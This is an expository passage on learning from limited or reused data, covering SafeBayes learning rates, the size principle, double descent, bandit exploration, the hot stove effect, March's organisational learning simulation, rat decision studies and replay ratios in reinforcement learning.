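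Dropping the prior doesn't prevent confident errors either. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a learner that estimates a success rate from the observed share of successes alone. If the true rate is 60%, three attempts all fail about 6% of the time, and the learner then concludes that success is impossible, an error that almost any prior would have prevented.

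### Inferring how far a word or rule applies

People or systems that learn from few examples also have to decide how far to generalise. Tenenbaum and Griffiths analysed this in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). Under their size principle, when examples are drawn at random from a category, smaller categories that contain all the examples gain probability over larger ones, because each member of a smaller category is more likely to be drawn. This advantage grows with each example.

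Suppose a traveller at a market hears the seller use an unfamiliar word for a red apple. The stall has 40 apples, ten of them red. The word might mean "apple" or it might be the name of the red variety, and the traveller starts with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the seller picks examples at random from everything the word covers, any particular red apple has a one in ten chance of being picked under the narrow meaning and a one in 40 chance under the broad one. Each red example therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow meaning by four. In general,

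new odds of narrow to broad = old odds × (size of broad ÷ size of narrow)^(number of examples)

| Red apples named | Probability of the narrow meaning | Probability of the broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

If the word names only the red variety, applying it to green apples is an overgeneralisation. After one example, the traveller thinks the word is as likely as not to cover green apples. After three, the probability is down to 6%, even though nobody has told the traveller that the word excludes green apples. The absence of green apples counts as evidence only because the traveller assumes that the examples were random.

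That assumption may be false. Perhaps the seller names whatever is at the front of the stall, where all the apples are red. The examples would then have been red under either meaning, so they shouldn't change the traveller's beliefs. A traveller who still treats them as random ends up 94% sure of the narrow meaning. If the word means "apple", that traveller is confidently wrong about 30 of the 40 apples on the stall, and more red examples from the front will strengthen the mistake.

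The reverse error causes lasting overgeneralisation. Suppose the word names the red variety and the seller does choose at random, but the traveller assumes that the choice of examples carries no information. The traveller's probability for the broad meaning then stays at 80% however many examples the seller gives, and the traveller keeps using the word for green apples until somebody objects. Young children also apply words too broadly, though not necessarily for this reason.

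### When every candidate is wrong

In the market example, one of the two meanings was correct, but often none of the candidates is, because the learner's model of how the data arise leaves something out. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) notes that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a wrong model.

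*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the danger with coins. A learner believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. In fact the coin is fair, so both candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% candidate by four and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the learner has about a 37% chance of seeing a split at least that uneven and becoming almost certain of one of the two candidates.

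Their main experiment used regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The learner combined models that used from zero to 50 of the available inputs, while the outcome depended on four. When all the assumptions were correct, standard Bayesian updating worked very well, and adding irrelevant inputs did no harm.

Grünwald and van Ommen then broke one assumption that every candidate made, that the noise is equally strong in all examples. In the new data, about half the examples had zero for every input and an outcome of exactly zero, and the rest had twice the original noise variance. The zero examples contain no mistakes, since they lie exactly on the line the learner should find. The candidates also still included the right weights for the four inputs.

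Even so, the learner favoured models with far too many inputs, and up to about 100 examples its average squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. It was also overconfident, as its actual error was larger than its posterior predicted. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 possible inputs than with 50.

This happens because Bayesian updating scores predictions by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. By blending many complicated candidates, the learner could predict the zero examples very precisely, which improved its log loss more than its poor predictions elsewhere worsened it. The blend therefore had a better log loss than the best single candidate but a worse squared error. In one run, the blend's lead in log loss grew so large that it had less than a one in ten trillion chance of occurring under the learner's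 own assumptions.

### Giving the evidence less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen repair the problem by raising the likelihood to a power η (eta), which they call the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. In the coin example, η = 0.1 reduces odds of a million to one to four to one. When a learner estimates an average from normally distributed observations, halving η has the same effect on the posterior as doubling the assumed noise variance. This lowers the Kalman gain, so each observation moves the estimate less.

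The best rate depends on how the data really arise, which the learner doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data:

1. Take a list of possible rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 0.004.
2. For each rate, go through the examples in order and compute the posterior from the earlier examples only.
3. Find the log loss that each candidate would incur on the next example, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities as weights.
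4. Add up the averages over all examples and choose the rate with the smallest total.

The third step makes the method work. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to coins with 20% and 80% heads. The blend of the two predicts heads with a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit. If heads comes up, the candidates' separate losses are 2.32 and 0.32 bits, an average of 1.32. SafeBayes uses this average, so a blend gains nothing from predicting better than its parts do on average. If the posterior is concentrated on candidates that make nearly the same prediction, the two scores are almost equal and there is little reason to lower the learning rate. Choosing the rate by the blend's own log loss, as a conventional Bayesian method would, kept the rate close to 1 and didn't fix the problem.

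In the regression experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples to reach a given squared error when half of them were zeros, roughly as expected, since the zeros carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly less accurate than standard updating. In one such test it was more accurate, because the prior allowed for much larger weights than the true ones and a lower learning rate kept the estimates closer to zero.

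Lowering the rate gives the prior more influence, so it increases error when the prior itself is wrong. In the earlier example with four observations and a guess that is off by 2, setting η to one half raises the mean squared error from 1.06 to 1.81.

The failure can't occur if every blend of candidates is itself a candidate, because a blend then has no advantage over the best candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether similar problems occur in practice, though smaller effects persisted when the easy examples were close to zero rather than exactly zero. Standard updating is still the right choice for someone who cares only about log loss.

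The proof behind SafeBayes needs conditions too. The probabilities that any two candidates give the same outcome must differ by at most a fixed factor, and the prior must give enough weight to candidates near the best one. Regression with normal noise breaks the first condition, so the case for SafeBayes there rests on the experiments. The proof's guarantee also covers only the average of all the posteriors so far, not the latest one.

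Later work has questioned how much the rate matters. McLatchie and colleagues proved that once the posterior has concentrated around one candidate, predictions are nearly the same for any fixed range of rates, even if the model is wrong. This is compatible with the regression failure, which happened while the posterior was still spread over many different candidates. But their result limits the benefit of a lower rate to the period before the posterior concentrates. It also means adjusting the rate can't make predictions well calibrated in large samples, because the best candidate in a wrong model is generally not calibrated itself.

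Good estimates and accurate intervals can require different learning rates. In one set of simulations in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), SafeBayes learned faster, choosing rates of about 0.97, while a method that aims for accurate intervals chose rates of about 0.23. With 400 observations, SafeBayes had a squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the other method. But SafeBayes was much more overconfident, and only 62% of its intervals contained the target value, compared with 96% for the other method. Jewson adds that a single rate can't in general correct the reported uncertainty of every quantity in a model at once. He also reviews alternatives, such as noise models that allow for extreme values.

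Researchers have not settled on a way to choose the rate. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared several methods in simulations where the model left out a relevant input. SafeBayes produced rates that approached a constant as the sample size, n, grew. Bayesian cross-validation, which tests each rate on one held-out observation at a time, produced rates that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. When the rate shrinks that fast, all n observations together carry no more weight than a fixed number would, so the prior's influence does not fade as the sample grows.

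A lower learning rate isn't always better either. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) notes that Bayesian neural networks typically predict better with a sharpened posterior, which gives the evidence more than its normal weight. A user whose model is wrong therefore has reason to test other learning rates, but can't tell from that alone whether the rate should be higher or lower.

### Double descent

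Textbooks often draw the bias–variance trade-off as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains adjustable weights, its bias falls and its variance rises, so error on new cases first falls and then rises. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019) that error can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. Error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit every training example exactly, and falls as the model gains more, sometimes to below its earlier minimum.

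At the peak, essentially one setting of the weights fits the training data, and it often needs extreme values to reproduce the noise. A larger model has many settings that fit, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights. That tendency acts as an implicit prior.

The same peak can appear when the model size is fixed and the sample grows. In the example below, an outcome depends on five of 100 independent, normally distributed inputs. The noise variance is 0.25, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1, excluding noise. The figures come from standard formulas for linear regression, and the figures for the penalised learner are large-sample approximations.

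| Examples | All 100 inputs, no penalty | All 100 inputs, best penalty on large weights | The right five inputs | Five wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 1.14 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples more than triples the error. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that deep networks can behave this way too, and that quadrupling the training data sometimes made test results worse. A penalty of the right strength removes the peak in this example. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, strong weight decay, when training on a fixed supply of text.

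Double descent shows that a larger model need not have a larger error. The decomposition still holds on both sides of the peak because it is an algebraic identity. A learner also still needs assumptions when examples are scarce. With 20 examples, the learners that use all 100 inputs have removed only about 15% of the error of always predicting zero, while the learner restricted to the five inputs that matter has removed 91%. A learner restricted to five irrelevant inputs does worse than always predicting zero, and is still slightly worse after 200 examples.

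## Choosing how long to explore before settling

Unlike most of the learners so far, a doctor testing two drugs has to choose her examples, because she sees only how each patient responds to the drug she gives. Testing both drugs for longer gives her better evidence, but more patients get the worse drug during the test. If she settles early, she spares those patients but may give the worse drug to every later patient.

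### Regret and simple regret

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. On each trial, the learner picks one of several options and receives a random reward. Each option has its own average reward, which the learner doesn't know. Regret is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start:

regret = sum over all trials of (average reward of the best option − average reward of the chosen option)

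If one drug cures 60% of patients and the other 40%, each patient who gets the worse drug adds 0.2 to the regret. A hundred such patients add 20, the expected number of missed cures.

Regret measures the reward lost to mistakes made while learning. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) instead studied simple regret, which is the gap in average reward between the best option and the one the learner finally recommends. In the drug example, the expected simple regret is 0.2 times the chance of settling on the wrong drug.

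Whether regret or simple regret matters depends on who bears the consequences of testing. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are also the patients, so regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares mainly about the formula it will sell, so it should use simple regret. This distinction matches the one between early and lasting error.

### How long to test two options

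The simplest strategy is explore-then-commit. The learner tries each option m times, then uses the one with the better average for all remaining trials. With two options whose success rates differ by 0.2 and 1,000 trials in total, the expected regret is

0.2 × m + 0.2 × (1,000 − 2m) × chance of a wrong choice

The first term is the cost of trying the worse option m times, and the second is the cost of a wrong commitment.

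Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of bounded random values is to fall far from its expected value, so it gives an upper limit on the chance of a wrong choice. To win the comparison, the worse option has to make up an expected shortfall of 0.2 × m successes over 2m independent trials. The chance of that is at most exp(−2 × (0.2m)² ÷ 2m), which simplifies to exp(−0.04m).

This limit holds for any two success rates that differ by 0.2. When the rates are known, the binomial distribution gives the actual chance. The last two columns show the results for rates of 60% and 40%, with ties settled by a coin toss.

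| Trials of each option | Wrong choice, at most | Expected regret, at most | Wrong choice, actual | Expected regret, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 133 | 19% | 38 |
| 25 | 37% | 75 | 8% | 20 |
| 50 | 14% | 34 | 2% | 14 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 23 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 200 | 0.03% | 40 | under 0.01% | 40 |

Settling after ten trials of each option leads to high regret because the learner often commits to the worse one. After 200 trials of each it almost never does, but it has already used the worse option 200 times. Regret is actually lowest at about 50 trials of each, while someone who relied on the guarantee would run about 90. The guarantee is cautious, and at ten trials it is useless because the error rate it allows is no better than guessing.

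The best stopping point also depends on the size of the difference, which the learner doesn't know in advance. In general the limit on the error rate is exp(−m × gap²), so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed for the same guarantee. If the drugs cured 52.5% and 47.5% of patients, the learner would still choose wrongly about 24% of the time after 100 trials of each. But each wrong choice would do less harm, and the expected regret would be about 15, lower than with the larger gap.

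### Why exploration can't stop completely

If a learner commits for good to the wrong choice, its losses keep growing. After 100 trials of each drug, the 0.2% chance of choosing the wrong one hardly matters over the next 800 patients, but over a million patients it means a loss of more than 400 cures on average. The learner has to go on exploring to keep regret low over longer runs.

Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how much exploration that takes. Their bound applies to learners that do well whatever the success rates happen to be. In the long run, the regret of any such learner grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials, n. For yes-or-no rewards and two options, the bound is

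regret ≥ (gap ÷ d) × ln n, approximately, for large n

where d measures how quickly results reveal that the worse option isn't the better one. If p is the worse success rate and q the better one, then d = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For rates of 40% and 60%, d is about 0.081. Each tenfold increase in the number of trials therefore requires about 28 more tries of the worse option, at a cost of about 5.7 successes.

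Some strategies reach this logarithmic rate without knowing the gap. One family, called UCB (for upper confidence bound), gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(α × ln(trials so far) ÷ times this option was tried)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. Suppose that after 100 trials one option has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and the other 0.4 over 20. With α = 2, their scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so the learner tries the second option next, despite its lower average. While an option goes untried, its bonus keeps growing, though ever more slowly, so the learner never permanently abandons any option.

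### Low regret and the final choice

Low regret does guarantee a fairly good final choice. Bubeck and colleagues note that if the learner picks its final option at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, the expected simple regret (how far that option falls short of the best) is the total expected regret divided by the number of trials. A total expected regret of 20 over 1,000 trials would give an expected simple regret of 0.02.

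Their main theorem shows what low regret costs. If a learner's regret grows no faster than some function of n, its expected simple regret can't shrink faster than

(smallest gap ÷ 2) × exp(−D × that function)

for at least one ordering of the options, where D is a constant that depends on the problem. When regret grows like ln n, this limit is a power of n, such as 1/n². Exploring all options equally has a much higher regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially with n.

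When the number of trials doubles, an error that falls like 1/n² drops to a quarter of its size, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. Under an exponential decline, doubling the trials squares the error, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that the two goals require different algorithms.

The proof considers the case where the best option repeatedly fails by chance. An option that succeeds 60% of the time fails k times in a row with probability 0.4^k. In n trials, a learner with very low regret tries an option that looks poor only about ln n times, so the chance that the best option fails every one of those times falls only as a power of n. If the learner explores all options equally, the best option gets a fixed share of the trials, and the chance that it always fails falls exponentially with n.

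The theorem needs at least three options, so it doesn't cover the two-drug example. It also describes only what happens when n is large. With many options and a moderate number of trials, UCB can make the better final choice, because it soon concentrates on the promising options while equal exploration spreads its trials across all of them. In simulations with 20 options, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB did better at moderate n, and they never saw equal exploration overtake it. They explain that by the time it would have done so, the simple regret was usually tiny, sometimes too small for the computer to represent. The theorem is therefore a weak reason for someone with limited trials to avoid low-regret methods.

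### The hot stove effect

An early mistake can last if it leads the learner to avoid the experiences that would correct it. The delta rule's estimate of a bus journey's time could go wrong after one unusual trip, but the next trip would start to correct it. If the newcomer had never taken that bus again after one slow journey, no later trip could have corrected the estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will afterwards avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones. People and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change, which others had attributed to their character or culture. Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative explanation.

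The effect works in four steps:

1. The learner tries an option, and chance makes the results better or worse than the option's true average.
2. If the results were too good, the learner overestimates the option and chooses it again.
3. The new results are usually closer to the average, so they correct the overestimate.
4. If the results were too bad, the learner avoids the option, gets no new results, and keeps the underestimate.

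The speed of adjustment determines how much bad luck it takes for a learner to give up on the better option. Suppose a diner's usual restaurant always scores 5. A new restaurant serves a good meal, worth 10, on 80% of visits and a bad one, worth 0, on the rest, so it averages 8. The diner's initial estimate for the new restaurant is also 8. The diner updates this estimate by the delta rule after each visit, and stops going once the estimate falls below 5.

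| Learning rate | Bad meals in a row, from the start, before the diner leaves | Chance of leaving the better restaurant within five visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.03% |

At a rate of 0.5, a single bad meal always sends the diner back to the worse restaurant, even after a run of good meals, and the diner never learns that the new one was better. A slower rate makes this error rarer, though over enough visits a long run of bad meals could still drive any of these diners away. But if the new restaurant served only bad meals, the fast learner would leave after one and the slowest after five.

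People often reduce their contact with a disappointing option without avoiding it altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains in that case. In his example, payoffs vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

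If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones pull the final average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new payoff leaves the final average at about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts affect the final average more, so its expected value is −0.141 and it is negative 59% of the time. The bias comes entirely from basing the amount of further data on early results, not from a flaw in how the learner processes its data.

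Denrell also gives a formula for the size of the bias:

bias = −s × √k × (h − l) ÷ (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

Here s is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k is the number of payoffs the learner observes before reacting, and h and l are the numbers it takes after a good and a bad start. If the learner waits for 20 payoffs instead of two, the bias shrinks from −0.141 to about −0.025. The size of the bias is proportional to s, so it is largest for risky options.

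Bayesian learners partly solve the problem by giving small samples less weight. Denrell proved that the average belief across many such learners equals the average of the prior, so they have no bias as a group. But if payoffs and prior both follow normal distributions and higher beliefs lead to larger samples, most learners end up below that average, balanced by a minority with very favourable beliefs. Learners who start with a high belief collect much more evidence afterwards than those who start low, so more learners drop below the average than move back above it.

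### Testing the effect on people

The hot stove effect is hard to isolate in experiments because people who learn from experience have other biases too. For example, they tend to rely on a few remembered outcomes, which leads them to overlook rare ones. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, used a task in which these two tendencies should have opposite effects on people's choices. Participants chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2.

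A person who remembers only the last two results from the riskier but better button will recall no zeros 64% of the time, and so will tend to prefer it. The hot stove effect predicts the opposite, since a zero drives people away before they learn how rare zeros are. In an earlier study by Barron and Erev, 48 people chose the riskier button 63% of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger tendency. In Fujikawa's study, 42 students chose it 48% of the time, and he concluded that the hot stove effect is about as important as reliance on small samples.

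That conclusion rests on comparing two groups from different studies, and individuals varied widely around the average. Five students chose the better button more than 90% of the time, while eight chose it less than 4% of the time. Four of those eight pressed it only once or twice in 400 trials, which fits the hot stove effect if they got a zero. Two others never pressed it, so a bad experience with it can't explain their choices.

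A more direct test would vary whether the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. When it does, people still get information about an option they avoid. Fujikawa observes that much of the clearest evidence for neglect of rare outcomes comes from experiments that show both payoffs, a design that removes the hot stove effect. Mathematically, the effect must occur whenever people sample less of what has disappointed them, but it is less certain how much of their behaviour it explains.

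### Fast learners in an organisation

Learners who copy each other can settle too early as a group, even if copying makes each of them more accurate at first. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people facing 30 yes-or-no facts. For each fact, each person starts with a belief that is randomly right, wrong or neutral. The organisation also has a code, a set of official beliefs that all start neutral.

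In each period, people and code learn from each other:

- Wherever the code takes a position that differs from a person's belief, the person adopts the code's position with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate.
- The code looks to the people who are right about more facts than it is. Where most of them disagree with it, it may switch to their view, and it is more likely to do so the larger their majority.

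Nobody in the model observes the world directly. Knowledge improves only because the code is updated to match the beliefs of its best-informed members, including their mistakes, and everyone else copies the code. Eventually the code and all the members' beliefs are identical, and they stop changing whether they are true or false.

March ran each setting 80 times. Faster socialisation brought agreement sooner but left the organisation with less knowledge. Knowledge was highest by far when the code learned quickly and people learned slowly. When people learned quickly, a slow-learning code led to more knowledge than a fast-learning one.

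The code is usually more accurate than the average person, so adopting its beliefs quickly helps that person. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If someone is right about a fact and the code is wrong, a socialisation rate of 0.9 leaves that person a 10% chance of still holding the correct belief after one period and almost none after five. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is still 59% after five periods, which gives the code much more time to learn the correct belief.

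March also simulated organisations that mixed fast learners, with a learning rate of 0.9, and slow ones, with a rate of 0.1. These ended up knowing more than uniform organisations with the same average rate. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement in the code, while the fast learners gained most of the knowledge from it. Individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly when others are learning fast, even though the organisation needs some of them to.

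New recruits can supply the missing disagreement. They know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already. Moderate staff turnover improved the code when socialisation was fast, but turnover made it worse when socialisation was slow. Turnover mattered most when the world changed, which March modelled by giving each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then decayed to no better than chance, because people who all agreed had nothing left to learn from each other. When 10% of the members were replaced in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge. The benefits were again uneven, since long-serving members gained from the turnover of others.

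These results depend on people learning only through the code. Someone who could check a belief against the world could correct a shared error, so the simulation applies best where feedback is rare or slow.

### Rats that gave up early reward

Rats face a related choice about how long to look before answering. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) trained 26 rats to tell two visual objects apart. A rat licked a central port to see an object, then licked the left or right port to answer. A correct answer earned water, and a wrong one led to a delay.

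The researchers analysed the answers with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Lowering the threshold makes answers faster but increases errors. For any level of skill, one threshold maximises the water a rat earns per unit of time. After training, more than half the rats earned over 99% of the maximum for their level of skill.

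Early in training they did not. A rat that can't yet tell the objects apart is right half the time however long it looks, so it would earn most by guessing at once. The rats responded slowly instead, and one that the researchers describe in detail gave up over 20% of the reward rate it could have had. Masís and colleagues argue that this was an investment in learning. In their model, while accuracy is near 50%,

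reward rate ≈ 0.5 ÷ (decision time + other time per trial)

learning speed is proportional to decision time ÷ (decision time + other time per trial)

If the rest of each trial takes 3 seconds, lengthening the decision time from half a second to one second lowers the reward rate by 12.5% and raises the learning speed by 75%. In simulations, learners that started slowly soon overtook those that maximised immediate reward, and earned more in total. The best schedule began with extremely slow responses, but it required knowing in advance how long the task would last and how much there was to learn. Simpler rules that began with moderately slow responses earned 99% as much as the best schedule.

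Njaradi and colleagues found a similar tolerance for inaccurate forecasts in their model of learning effort. Their best schedule also starts with a loss, and a learner that misjudged its final performance by up to 20% still did better than with the best fixed learning rate. So a learner may not need an exact forecast to benefit from accepting an early loss.

Masís and colleagues tested whether slow responses cause faster learning by giving trained rats a new pair of objects. They required seven rats to respond more slowly than their previous average and five to respond faster. Both groups began with similar accuracy, and the slow group then improved more quickly. Longer viewing can raise accuracy without more learning, so the researchers also estimated how much information each rat drew from the image per unit of time. This rate also rose faster in the slow group. The slow group earned less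 reward per unit of time at first and more from about halfway through, but its lead in total reward was not statistically significant.

The groups were small, and the estimate of learning depends on the drift-diffusion model being roughly right. The analysis also excluded one rat from the fast-responding group because it failed to learn, which if anything made fast responding look better than it was. In this task, the faster learners did not make more errors, but they took more time and got less water early on.

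Another experiment tested whether rats slow down only when there is something to learn. Sixteen rats saw new visible objects, and eight saw transparent or nearly transparent images. The first group slowed down for many sessions before returning to its usual pace. The second group slowed down briefly in the first session and then responded faster than before. The second group was wrong about half the time throughout, which rules out the explanation that rats simply slow down after errors.

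Two other studies support parts of this account. In *Answering hastily retards learning*, Yawata, Makino and Ikegaya (2018) trained 22 rats to poke their noses into one of two holes depending on a light. The rats that responded faster needed more sessions to reach 80% correct. This is a correlation, so some other difference between the rats could explain it. In *Learning to Choose*, rats learned the reward value of each image before they had to choose between images. They still made their first choices slowly and sped up with experience. Some early slowness may therefore come from learning how to choose, but the rats in the experiment with visible objects already knew the task and still slowed down.

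## Training more on each experience

A robot that learns by trial and error spends time on every attempt and may damage itself. If it stores its attempts and trains on them repeatedly, it may need fewer attempts. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, this reuse can more than halve the number of interactions needed, but it can also leave the agent almost unable to learn.

### Replay and the update-to-data ratio

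After each interaction with its environment, an agent saves a record of the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation in a replay buffer. To train the agent, the program draws a random batch of these records and uses it to update the network's weights. The update-to-data ratio, also called the replay ratio, is the number of these updates per new interaction. At a ratio of 32, a million interactions lead to 32 million updates.

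Early records are used more often because they stay in the buffer longer. If the buffer keeps every record and each batch contains 256 of them, the program uses the record from interaction i about ratio × 256 × ln(1,000,000 ÷ i) times over a million interactions.

| Record from interaction | Uses at a ratio of 1 | Uses at a ratio of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 57,000 |
| 500,000 | 180 | 5,700 |
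| 900,000 | 27 | 860 |

A higher ratio multiplies all these counts equally, so it doesn't change the relative advantage of early records. But it makes the agent train much more at the start, when the buffer holds very little.

### How value estimates become too high

Many agents learn by estimating values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight for every step the agent has to wait for it. Instead of waiting to see the whole total, the program trains the network towards a target:

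target = reward + discount × highest estimated value in the next situation

Bootstrapping means using the network's own estimates as part of the training target. Unlike ordinary labels, these targets change as the network trains, so errors in the estimates can feed back into the targets.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Pressing either one gives 1 point and doesn't change the machine, so with a discount of 0.9 each button's value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A learner's estimate of each value is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 in three cases out of four, so it averages 11. The average target is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 instead of 10.

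Training then moves the estimates towards 10.9. If they vary around that figure by the same amount, the next average target is 1 + 0.9 × 11.9, or 11.71. The estimates keep rising until they settle at 19, almost twice the true value.

The outcome is worse if the errors grow with the estimates. If each of the two estimates is 25% too high or too low, the higher one is on average 12.5% too high. Since 0.9 × 1.125 is more than 1, the estimates grow without limit, reaching about 230 after 100 rounds and more than 20 million after 1,000. With errors of 20%, they would settle at 100.

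Every record in this example is correct, so the overestimates come entirely from how the program computes its targets. In practice, the overestimated actions are often ones the agent hasn't tried, and trying them produces records that can correct the error. A real network moves only part of the way towards its target at each update, so one round takes many updates. But a higher update-to-data ratio allows more rounds between new experiences.

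A common defence is to train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates for each action. In the button example, each button's lower estimate is 8 three times out of four. Taking the higher of the two buttons' results then gives 9.75 on average, so an overestimate of 1 becomes an underestimate of 0.25. Underestimates don't build up in the same way, but they can make an agent less likely to try good actions.

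In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced REDQ (randomised ensembled double Q-learning), which trains a larger ensemble of value networks and takes the lowest estimate from a random few of them. Comparing more estimates makes the targets more pessimistic, so the designer can balance overestimation against underestimation by choosing how many to compare. REDQ made many updates per interaction possible, but it requires training more networks.

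### Overfitting to early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues offered a different explanation for why heavy reuse fails. They argued that agents have a "primacy bias", meaning that they overfit their first experiences and then can't learn properly from later ones. Many of their experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Its critic network estimates values, and its actor network chooses actions.

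In the most extreme test, an agent learning to make a four-legged robot run collected 100 interactions and trained on them for 100,000 updates. It then went back to one update per interaction, but it still hadn't recovered after almost a million more interactions.

The researchers also trained an agent on the same task with nine updates per interaction, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which trained at the same ratio and quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough data to learn the task, but its weights prevented it from using that data. This differs from the hot stove effect, where an error persists because the learner stops collecting evidence. The result also shows that heavy reuse can work if the agent starts with a large buffer.

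Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's weights to random values while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives SAC's scores, out of 1,000, on ten simulated tasks. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Updates per interaction | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
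| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Every agent had the same number of interactions on a given task. Without resets, more updates per interaction led to lower scores. With resets, agents scored highest at 32 updates per interaction, well above the best score without them. At one update per interaction, resets seemed to lower scores, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so chance could explain the difference.

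Performance drops sharply after each reset. In one task it recovered within a few thousand interactions, but a robot already at work would make extra mistakes during that time. Recovery depends on keeping the buffer, and an agent whose buffer was also emptied had to learn almost from scratch.

Weight decay helped Kim and colleagues train on repeated text. Nikishin and colleagues tried 11 strengths of a similar penalty on large weights for the agent that had trained so heavily on 100 interactions, but none of them worked.

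A reset removes any fault in the weights it replaces, whether overfitting or runaway value estimates, so the success of resets doesn't prove that overfitting was the problem. Nikishin and colleagues show a run in which the value estimates became far too high and the agent failed, while an agent with resets learned the task.

### Diverging value estimates

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the extreme test on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agents collected 1,000 interactions and then trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. More early training generally delayed later learning but didn't make recovery impossible.

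During early training, the value estimates rose to extreme levels, even for actions in the replay buffer. Hussing and colleagues argue that this isn't overfitting, because an overfitted network should at least be accurate on its training data. Such errors are easy to spot because the true values have an upper limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, that limit is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

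The researchers suspected that the problem began with overestimates for untried actions, which the optimiser then amplified. The optimiser is the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. They used one called Adam, which relies on a running record of earlier changes. Keeping the agent's choices close to the actions in the buffer greatly reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it. In one version of the network, replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser early in training almost eliminated it.

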